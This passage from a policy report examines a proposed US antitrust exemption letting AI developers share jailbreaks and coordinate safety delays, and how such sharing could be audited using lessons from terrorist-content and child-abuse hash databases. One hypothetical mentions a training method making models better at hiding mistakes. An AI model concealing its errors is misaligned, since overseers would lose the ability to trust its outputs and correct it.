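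The sponsors have also tried to put the exemption into the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for about half a century. In June, Latta offered an earlier wording in the House, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which already covered both sharing and coordinated delay. In July, Schiff and Banks submitted an amendment to the Senate's defence bill. According to the Congressional Record, it "was ordered to lie on the table", meaning that senators could consider it later but had not adopted it.

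Reports in September differed. NDTV Profit carried a story citing one unnamed person who said the legislation had been added to the defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption's place in the bill was no longer certain.

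In early December, the final defence bill was still not public. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that lawmakers had cleared three measures on chip exports to China and that the full package could appear within days. Clearance made those measures much more likely to become law, but whether the antitrust exemption had survived the negotiations was still unclear. The September report that the exemption was in the bill therefore does not show that Congress had approved it.

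If the final package omits the exemption and Congress does not pass it separately, its sponsors will have to start again in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whitesides co-chairs a new bipartisan House group on AI safety, which could help. But Democrats have also promised to investigate AI companies, and some may not want to begin by exempting those companies from antitrust law.

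### The dispute in September

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow the most advanced AI work so that safety research could catch up. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he proposed three steps. First, each developer would give independent evaluators continuing access to its systems, which requires no agreement with competitors. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits, and eventually other governments would join.

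Under Amodei's plan, developers might agree that a model able to break into software on its own must pass certain safety checks before anyone develops it further. They might also limit the computing power used in training or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei saw that coordination between developers could be illegal, and wrote in a footnote that some of it could require "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". PYMNTS says he asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors develop safety standards without being accused of collusion.

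Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so. He compared the work to airlines cooperating on safety. According to Asianet Newsable, the talks seemed to concern safety cooperation, not a broader agreement to slow or halt development.

Lehane and Amodei may not have been disagreeing, because Lehane was describing talks already under way, while Amodei wanted companies to be able to agree on limits. Still, Lehane's statement weakens the claim that antitrust law prevents developers from talking about safety at all. OpenAI's lawyers may have become more confident since June, when the Forum testified that its members were cautious, or the talks may have avoided the riskier subjects.

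FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the same day that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thought AI companies wanted barriers to protect them from challengers, and called this "moat digging". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on development limits.

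His suspicion is reasonable for joint limits. Three leading developers could set a safety check that costs a hypothetical $50 million, which they could easily afford and a start-up could not. They might sincerely believe the check was necessary and still benefit from losing a competitor. The objection has less force against sharing a jailbreak, because a warning makes it harder to enter the market only if the large companies keep it from newcomers.

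Smaller technology companies have also worried that a waiver would strengthen the leading companies, according to PYMNTS, but they have something to gain from clearer rules. In a comment to the antitrust agencies, a16z (2026), a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, argued that unclear rules are especially hard on small companies. The cost of an antitrust case can ruin even a company that did nothing wrong, so a small firm may avoid useful cooperation that a large one would risk.

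The bill would let small developers share warnings on the same terms as large ones. It would not require large developers to share warnings with small ones, so a start-up might be legally allowed to receive warnings but not get any.

### Why slowing down is legally harder

Suppose three developers discover that a new training method makes their models better at hiding mistakes. They can tell one another about the danger, and each can decide separately to stop using the method. If they instead promise one another to stop for six months, customers may have to wait longer for better models. A court could treat the promise as an agreement to restrict output and condemn it automatically, without applying the rule of reason.

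Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, shows that the antitrust risk of a pause depends on how developers arrange it. He considers a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but much higher if they formally agree to do so. Having each developer sign a separate contract with the same auditor would be easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

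Effective pauses are hard to make lawful because the features that make them work are also evidence against the companies. A developer is more likely to stop if its rivals have signed a contract, allow inspections and face a penalty for cheating. A plaintiff could use the same contract to prove that the rivals agreed to restrict their products.

Voluntary appeals avoid this problem but have not worked well. Felstead points to a 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause some training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. A company may still stop for its own reasons, as OpenAI did with some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI needed no exemption to do this, but its decision did not oblige competitors to do the same.

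A coordinated delay could sometimes help the public. Just Security cites a recent executive order that asked developers to let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Several developers might be willing to allow more time but fear losing customers to a rival that released sooner. If they could agree to wait, the government would get a longer review and none would fall behind the others.

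The same agreement could also help a company whose model was not ready. If two developers could release in March and the third needed until June, a three-month safety delay would keep the third from releasing later than its competitors. The bill would not protect a delay meant for this purpose, but someone would first have to discover the purpose, and customers would have trouble knowing when to look because the notice would be secret.

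The bill adds to the confusion between sharing information and slowing development. It permits both in the same section, but its official title refers only to "the sharing of artificial intelligence frontier model risks". The story carried by NDTV Profit likewise described the bill as a way for companies to share information and did not mention delays. Meanwhile, Ferguson was criticising agreements to limit development. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

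This makes it easy for people to misunderstand each other's positions. Someone who wants companies to exchange jailbreaks can seem to support a pause too, and opposition to a pause may lead others to reject useful warnings. Congress could avoid this by voting on the two permissions separately, since the sharing clause would work without the delay clause.

Congress could also set limits itself. Felstead points out that if a law required developers to stop when a model reached a certain level of danger, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. Elected officials would then make the decision instead of competitors, although he considers this the least likely solution in the near term.

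### Guidance or a review letter instead

The antitrust agencies could help without a new law by publishing guidance for the whole industry. Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a particular plan.

| | The bill | Agency guidance | A review letter for one arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Depends on Congress, but urgent sharing could begin at once after it passed | Agencies could act without Congress | Often months for each plan |
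| Certainty | Good for clear security threats, weaker where motives are mixed | Moderate, since officials can withdraw it | Good for federal enforcement against the plan described, poor for anything else |
| Private lawsuits | Gives companies a defence that they must prove | No protection | No protection |
| Risk of abuse | Moderate for sharing, high for secret delays | Low if limited to technical warnings | Low, because officials see the plan first |

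Guidance could come sooner than a law, but it has not come quickly. When the agencies asked for comments in February, CEI, a free-market research group, urged them to address AI safety and security. In April, the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. After the 2014 guidance on cyber threats, Congress took another 20 months to turn similar ideas into law. Just Security considers that pace too slow for AI.

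The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the present uncertainty does harm mainly by leading companies to narrow, delay or abandon projects. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Guidance seems the best first step for sharing jailbreaks and the technical traces of attacks. It could make clear to company lawyers that researchers may call a competitor about an urgent weakness without seeking approval each time. The bill's sharing clause would then add a defence against lawsuits by customers and other private plaintiffs, which guidance cannot provide.

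A review letter may suit DNA suppliers better than either. Two suppliers could tell the Justice Department which refused customers they wanted to report to each other, what facts they would include and how a customer could correct a mistake. They would not have to show that AI was involved. ProMarket makes a similar case for asking the regulator first, so that cooperation for the public good does not harm competition. A narrow, carefully described plan should also make a private lawsuit harder to win.

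Companies that want a binding agreement to slow development have good reason to ask Congress for help, but Congress would be justified in demanding more from them than a secret notice. It could make the department publish each notice once the danger has passed, have every delay end on a fixed date unless the companies justify an extension, and require outside audits.

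## How a sharing arrangement could be audited

Companies that share threat information could let an outsider check what they do with it, but the outsider would need something to inspect. Technology firms have had this problem since December 2016, when they launched a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. In 2020, critics asked for an independent audit of the entries, but nobody appears to have published one. AI developers will soon have several new kinds of auditor, but most will examine one company at a time and could easily miss what companies send one another.

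### Fingerprints of terrorist content

In 2017, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which is responsible for the database. When a member finds a video of an attack on its service, it calculates a hash, a number that serves as the video's fingerprint, and adds the hash to the database. Other members calculate hashes for their own users' uploads and look for matches. Each company then decides under its own rules whether to remove a matching upload. The companies do not exchange the original video or the name of the person who posted it.

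At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Hashes outnumber items largely because people repost the same material in slightly altered forms. Material from one killing in Udaipur, India, accounts for nearly 120,000 hashes.

GIFCT had 39 members by then. Anthropic joined in 2025, while X, formerly Twitter, left. Only members that have signed an information-sharing agreement may use the database, and GIFCT names 23 services that use it or are preparing to, none of which are Anthropic's.

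GIFCT publishes its criteria for adding material to the database, the number of hashes linked to each attack, and a breakdown of hashes by type. About three-quarters of the hashes labelled by type concern the glorification of terrorist acts. But its account of the database does not give each company's contributions or the number of posts that companies removed because of a match.

Members can record whether they agree with an entry. Only about 2% of hashes had any such feedback at the end of 2025, the same share that GIFCT (2025) reported for the year before. Most of the feedback was favourable, but members choose which entries to comment on, so it is weak evidence about the other 98%.

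### Why outsiders could not check the entries

In February 2020, 18 human rights and civil liberties groups wrote to GIFCT's founding companies, arguing that the database "cannot be objectively evaluated". The Center for Democracy & Technology published the letter with a follow-up from July (CDT 2020). A hash is only a number, so an outsider with a copy of the database could not tell whether an entry came from propaganda, a news report or evidence of a war crime. The groups asked for an independent audit and a collection of the original material for an auditor to examine. They also declined to join GIFCT's advisory committee, partly because they feared it would only create an appearance of consultation.

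GIFCT then commissioned a review from BSR, a business and human rights consultancy. BSR's *Human Rights Assessment* (2021) drew on GIFCT's members and about 40 outside people and organisations. It found near-consensus that a third party should review the database. This support for the critics' main request carries some weight because GIFCT paid for the assessment.

The people BSR consulted disagreed about how to audit the shared hashes. Each company could keep the original material from which it made its hashes, but the auditor would have to visit every contributor. A central collection of originals would be more convenient, but it would attract thieves, and many countries make it illegal to host terrorist content. The auditor could instead compare the hashes with a separate collection of known terrorist material. BSR thought this the most feasible option in the short term, but a hash without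 a match might be either a mistake or new material.

Companies also delete the original content that an auditor would need to check a hash. BSR reported that American law let them keep most removed content for only 90 days, and recommended a legal exception for material that might serve as evidence. Once the original is deleted, even the company that added its hash to the shared database can't show that the hash belonged there.

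In 2024, researchers from START, an American terrorism research consortium, led a working group on GIFCT's database. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes the group's work as reviewing the criteria for adding material and proposing ways to improve accuracy and transparency. GIFCT's accounts of the database for 2024 and 2025 mention no outside check of the entries themselves. GIFCT says in *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* that it is preparing a report on what it has done since BSR's assessment.

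### A list that outsiders did check

Another organisation's audit shows that an outsider can check every entry in a shared list if somebody keeps the original files. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, shares a list of hashes of child sexual abuse material with technology companies. In 2023 it hired Concentrix, a content moderation company, to audit the list. Concentrix (2024) reported that nine moderators reviewed all 538,922 images and videos twice at NCMEC's secure site. They found 59 exceptions, about one in 9,000, which NCMEC removed within five business days.

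The result is reassuring, but the moderators worked very fast. If all nine worked eight-hour days throughout the eight-week audit, each would have judged about 3,000 items a day, most of them videos. They spent 40% to 65% of their time reviewing, which leaves roughly four to six seconds per item.

They also had an easier task than an auditor of GIFCT's database would have, because they could apply a definition in federal law, while governments disagree on what counts as terrorism. The audit did not cover how companies used the list, which matters just as much to someone whose post a company removes by mistake.

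The evidence conflicts on whether small companies usually review material that matches a shared hash. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* warns that smaller platforms have less capacity to do so. But people familiar with small companies told BSR that staff often reviewed such material by hand because the companies lacked automatic tools. An auditor would need the members' own records to find out how often they review matches.

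### The new auditors for AI

Five kinds of auditor or evaluator are planned for AI developers, but none is clearly responsible for examining a sharing arrangement between companies.

| Auditor or evaluator | Status | Would it reach an arrangement? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI | Only one company's side of it |
| Auditors on California's registry (AB 1405) | Signed into law | Only if another law or the companies called for such an audit |
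| Annual auditors in Illinois (SB 315) | Compulsory from 2028 | Only one company's side, and only where it bears on the law's duties |
| External auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary | Probably only one company's side |
| Registered evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill | Proposed | Only if the final law included exchanges between companies |

The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed in September to embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access, as Dario Amodei had proposed, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. An evaluator inside Anthropic might see what its staff did with a jailbreak shared by OpenAI, but could not see what Google did with a warning from Anthropic. Evaluators at different companies could compare what they had seen only if all their contracts allowed it.

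From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the state's AI safety law and their internal controls, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The frontier AI laws in California and New York do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

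Under the Illinois law, a developer will have to give its auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If the developer's published safety framework promised to warn other companies about certain dangers, the auditor could presumably check whether it had sent the warnings. But that audit would not require the companies that received the warnings to open their files. The law does not cover DNA suppliers unless they are also large AI developers.

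California's governor signed two bills in 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. The registry could help the Frontier Model Forum find a qualified auditor. However, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) described an earlier version of the bill as setting minimum standards for audits under state statutes. If the final law does the same, the standards might not apply to an audit the Forum commissioned voluntarily.

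Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the Forum's six members, did not sign it, so the accord's auditors would see only part of the Forum's exchange even if they looked at threat sharing.

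Companies could fill this gap themselves by writing an audit into their sharing agreement and requiring every member to cooperate. Congress could also make such an audit a condition of the proposed antitrust exemption.

### What an audit would check

In an invented example, three AI developers and two DNA suppliers share details of jailbreaks, banned accounts and refused customers through a small non-profit host. An auditor of the whole group would follow seven steps.

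1. **Read the written scope.** The members' agreement should define what they may share, with whom and for what purpose. An auditor can say that a customer's payment history falls outside "evidence of a false identity", but almost anything could fall within "information relevant to safety".

2. **Match the records of each exchange.** Every record should give the sender, the recipients, the time, the category and the purpose. If a developer recorded 40 warnings to a supplier and the supplier recorded only 38, the auditor would look for the other two. An auditor with access to only one of the companies would not notice the difference.

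3. **Look for competitively sensitive information.** Someone with antitrust training should read a sample of the messages and every message about an unreleased model. The auditor should also read the notes of meetings, since an employee is more likely to mention a release date in conversation than on a form.

4. **Check how members used what they received.** Access records can show whether a rival's test results reached product planners as well as safety staff. The auditor could also plant a few made-up biology questions with distinctive wrong answers in a shared test set. If a member's next model gave the same wrong answers, someone had probably used the set for training. NIST will use a similar kind of trick when it tests DNA screeners with disguised orders.

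5. **Compare access for large and small firms.** If the largest developer usually received warnings within a day and the smaller supplier waited nine days, the host should have to explain why. The auditor should also look at companies that applied and failed to join. GIFCT gives applicants free help to meet its membership conditions, which include publishing transparency reports and handling users' appeals.

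6. **Trace errors and appeals.** The auditor would pick some entries that members had withdrawn and check that every recipient had corrected its records. At the time of BSR's assessment, only the company that had added a hash to GIFCT's database could remove it. BSR suggested blocking a hash automatically after a certain number of disputes, until GIFCT had reviewed it.

7. **Publish totals.** The public report should say how many members contributed, how long warnings took to arrive, how many entries members disputed or corrected, and how many records the auditor read. It should also give the number of violations, even if the details have to stay secret.

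The second step needs the most preparation, because auditors can't reconstruct a year of exchanges from staff members' memories. The host has to keep records from the first day, in a form it can't change later without anyone noticing.

### A log that reveals changes

The host could keep a tamper-evident log, in which each entry's fingerprint depends partly on the fingerprint before it. If someone changes an old entry, its recorded fingerprint and the later ones no longer match when recalculated.

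In a toy version, each entry records only how many items a company sent. To calculate an entry's fingerprint, the host multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number of items, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. The starting fingerprint is 1.

| Entry | What happened | Items | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer A sends jailbreaks to B and C | 12 | 7 × 1 + 12 = 19 | 19 |
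| 2 | Supplier D tells supplier E about refused customers | 5 | 7 × 19 + 5 = 138 | 37 |
| 3 | Developer B sends banned accounts to A and C | 40 | 7 × 37 + 40 = 299 | 97 |
| 4 | Developer C sends test questions to A | 8 | 7 × 97 + 8 = 687 | 81 |

Supplier D later realises it should not have shared two of the five customers, and persuades the host to change the 5 to a 3. The second fingerprint becomes 35 instead of 37, which makes the third 83 and the fourth 84.

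The host could recalculate all the later fingerprints so that the altered log looked consistent. To prevent this, it should send the latest fingerprint to every member and the auditor after each new entry. If they had all received 81, a log that ended in 84 would show that someone had changed it.

The toy rule is easy to cheat. If the host also changed the third entry from 40 to 54, the last fingerprint would return to 81. Real systems use hash functions for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating change. They also calculate the fingerprint from the whole entry, including the names, date and purpose.

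The log can hold a fingerprint of each file while the sender keeps the file itself, so it doesn't have to contain the jailbreaks or customer names. This avoids a central store that thieves would target, but it could recreate GIFCT's problem if senders deleted their files. The agreement should therefore require senders to keep each file until the auditor has finished auditing that year, as far as privacy law allows.

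A log cannot reveal an exchange that nobody entered, such as a phone call between two executives, or show that an entry was true when the host wrote it. Requiring the sender and at least one recipient to confirm each entry would make false entries harder to create, though those parties could still agree to lie. If the host ran the log in a secure enclave, remote attestation could show which program was keeping it, but not whether entries were missing or false.

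### How many records to read

An auditor usually can't read every record. If 5% of the records in a large log break the rules, a record chosen at random has a 95% chance of being clean, and 60 such records have a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, chance of all being clean. An auditor who reads 60 random records and finds no violations therefore has fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 5%.

A clean sample is much weaker evidence against rare violations.

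| Share of records that break the rules | Chance that 60 random records all look clean | Chance that 300 random records all look clean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | Almost zero |
| 5% | 4.6% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 54.7% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 94.2% | 74.1% |

Some violations are serious even if they happen once. If a log of 5,000 records contained a single message in which two developers agreed on a release date, a random sample of 60 would have a 1.2% chance of including it. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests were easy to miss for the same reason. The auditor should read every record in the small categories where one violation could do great harm, such as results on unreleased models, and take a random sample of the rest.

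The auditor has to choose the sample, and should do so only after the host has sent out the latest fingerprint. Otherwise the host could alter the chosen records first. If a sender can't produce a file, the auditor should report that record as unverified instead of replacing it with another, because a company might lose embarrassing files more often than others.

Sampling would make an audit of GIFCT's database much easier than NCMEC's complete review. If 1% of the 408,000 distinct items did not belong there, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The auditor could spend several minutes on each sampled item and ask a specialist about the doubtful ones. The auditor would still need the originals and someone to decide whether a journalist's copy of an attack video counts as terrorist content.

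### Who sees what

In an assessment of Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share warnings about threats to children, BSR said that publishing details of how it worked could help people manipulate the system. Greater openness could also expose the companies to legal scrutiny and lead governments to press them for users' information. BSR suggested publishing some information and giving the rest only to selected people. It also recommended that Lantern's operator look into third-party audits and access for trusted researchers.

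A similar division could work for AI developers and DNA suppliers.

| Who | What they would see |
|---|---|
| Members | Items sent to them, the log of their own exchanges, and corrections |
| Auditor | The whole log and any file the auditor asks for, without redactions |
| Regulator | The full audit report, plus the records behind a serious violation |
| Public | The written scope, the audit method, totals, and the number and type of violations |

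Illinois will use a version of this approach for single companies. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the auditor will see unredacted material, and the developer will publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to a state agency and the attorney general. An auditor that can read everything needs strict limits on what it may reveal. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, which summarises a version of the bill from before it became law, lists bans on conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure.

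The hardest question to settle is how much the regulator should see. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fear of penalties could discourage sharing. But if the regulator saw only the public totals, it could not act when the auditor found two developers discussing prices. It seems reasonable to send the regulator individual records only after a serious violation, as long as the auditor, not the members, decides which violations are serious.

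Public totals can still identify a company in a small group, for example if they show one new capability warning in the month before a release. The group could publish the totals once a year and combine small categories. This would remove some detail, but the figures would be less useful to rivals by then.

The public would still have to trust the auditor's reading of material it couldn't see. The groups that wrote to GIFCT's founders argued that openness towards an advisory committee was not enough, because the companies' decisions affected people around the world. Publishing the method and the sample size would answer part of this objection. Critics could assess "the auditor chose 300 of 5,000 records at random, could not verify four and found two violations" more easily than "the auditor found no serious problems".

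### Who pays the auditor

GIFCT paid for BSR's assessment, and NCMEC chose Concentrix and signed the contract with it. An auditor that hopes for more work from the same client has a reason to soften its criticism. Neither fact shows that the reviewers held back, and BSR's assessment did include criticism.

Illinois will also let developers hire and pay their own auditors. The auditor can't have any other financial interest in the developer, and its payment can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which described the bill before it became law. The payment rule prevents a developer from withholding the fee after a bad report, but it alone doesn't prevent the developer from choosing a different auditor the following year.

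A sharing group could reduce that pressure by appointing its auditor for one nonrenewable term of, for example, four years. Members would pay into a common fund, and a regulator or an independent committee would choose the auditor. Members could object to a candidate who had recently worked for a competitor, but they could not dismiss the auditor for finding violations.

A government could pay for the audits instead, which would remove the members' financial influence. But the audits would then depend on public budgets, and companies might worry that the auditor would pass everything to enforcement officials. Philanthropic money would avoid both problems, though a donor could have its own views about AI and might stop paying.

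How members divide the cost also affects who can join. If an audit cost $200,000 a year, five companies splitting it equally would each pay $40,000. A large AI developer would hardly notice this, but a small DNA supplier might decide the exchange was not worth it. Charging by revenue would be fairer to the supplier, but the auditor would then depend mostly on the largest members' money, so the group would need to collect all four years' fees before the audits began.
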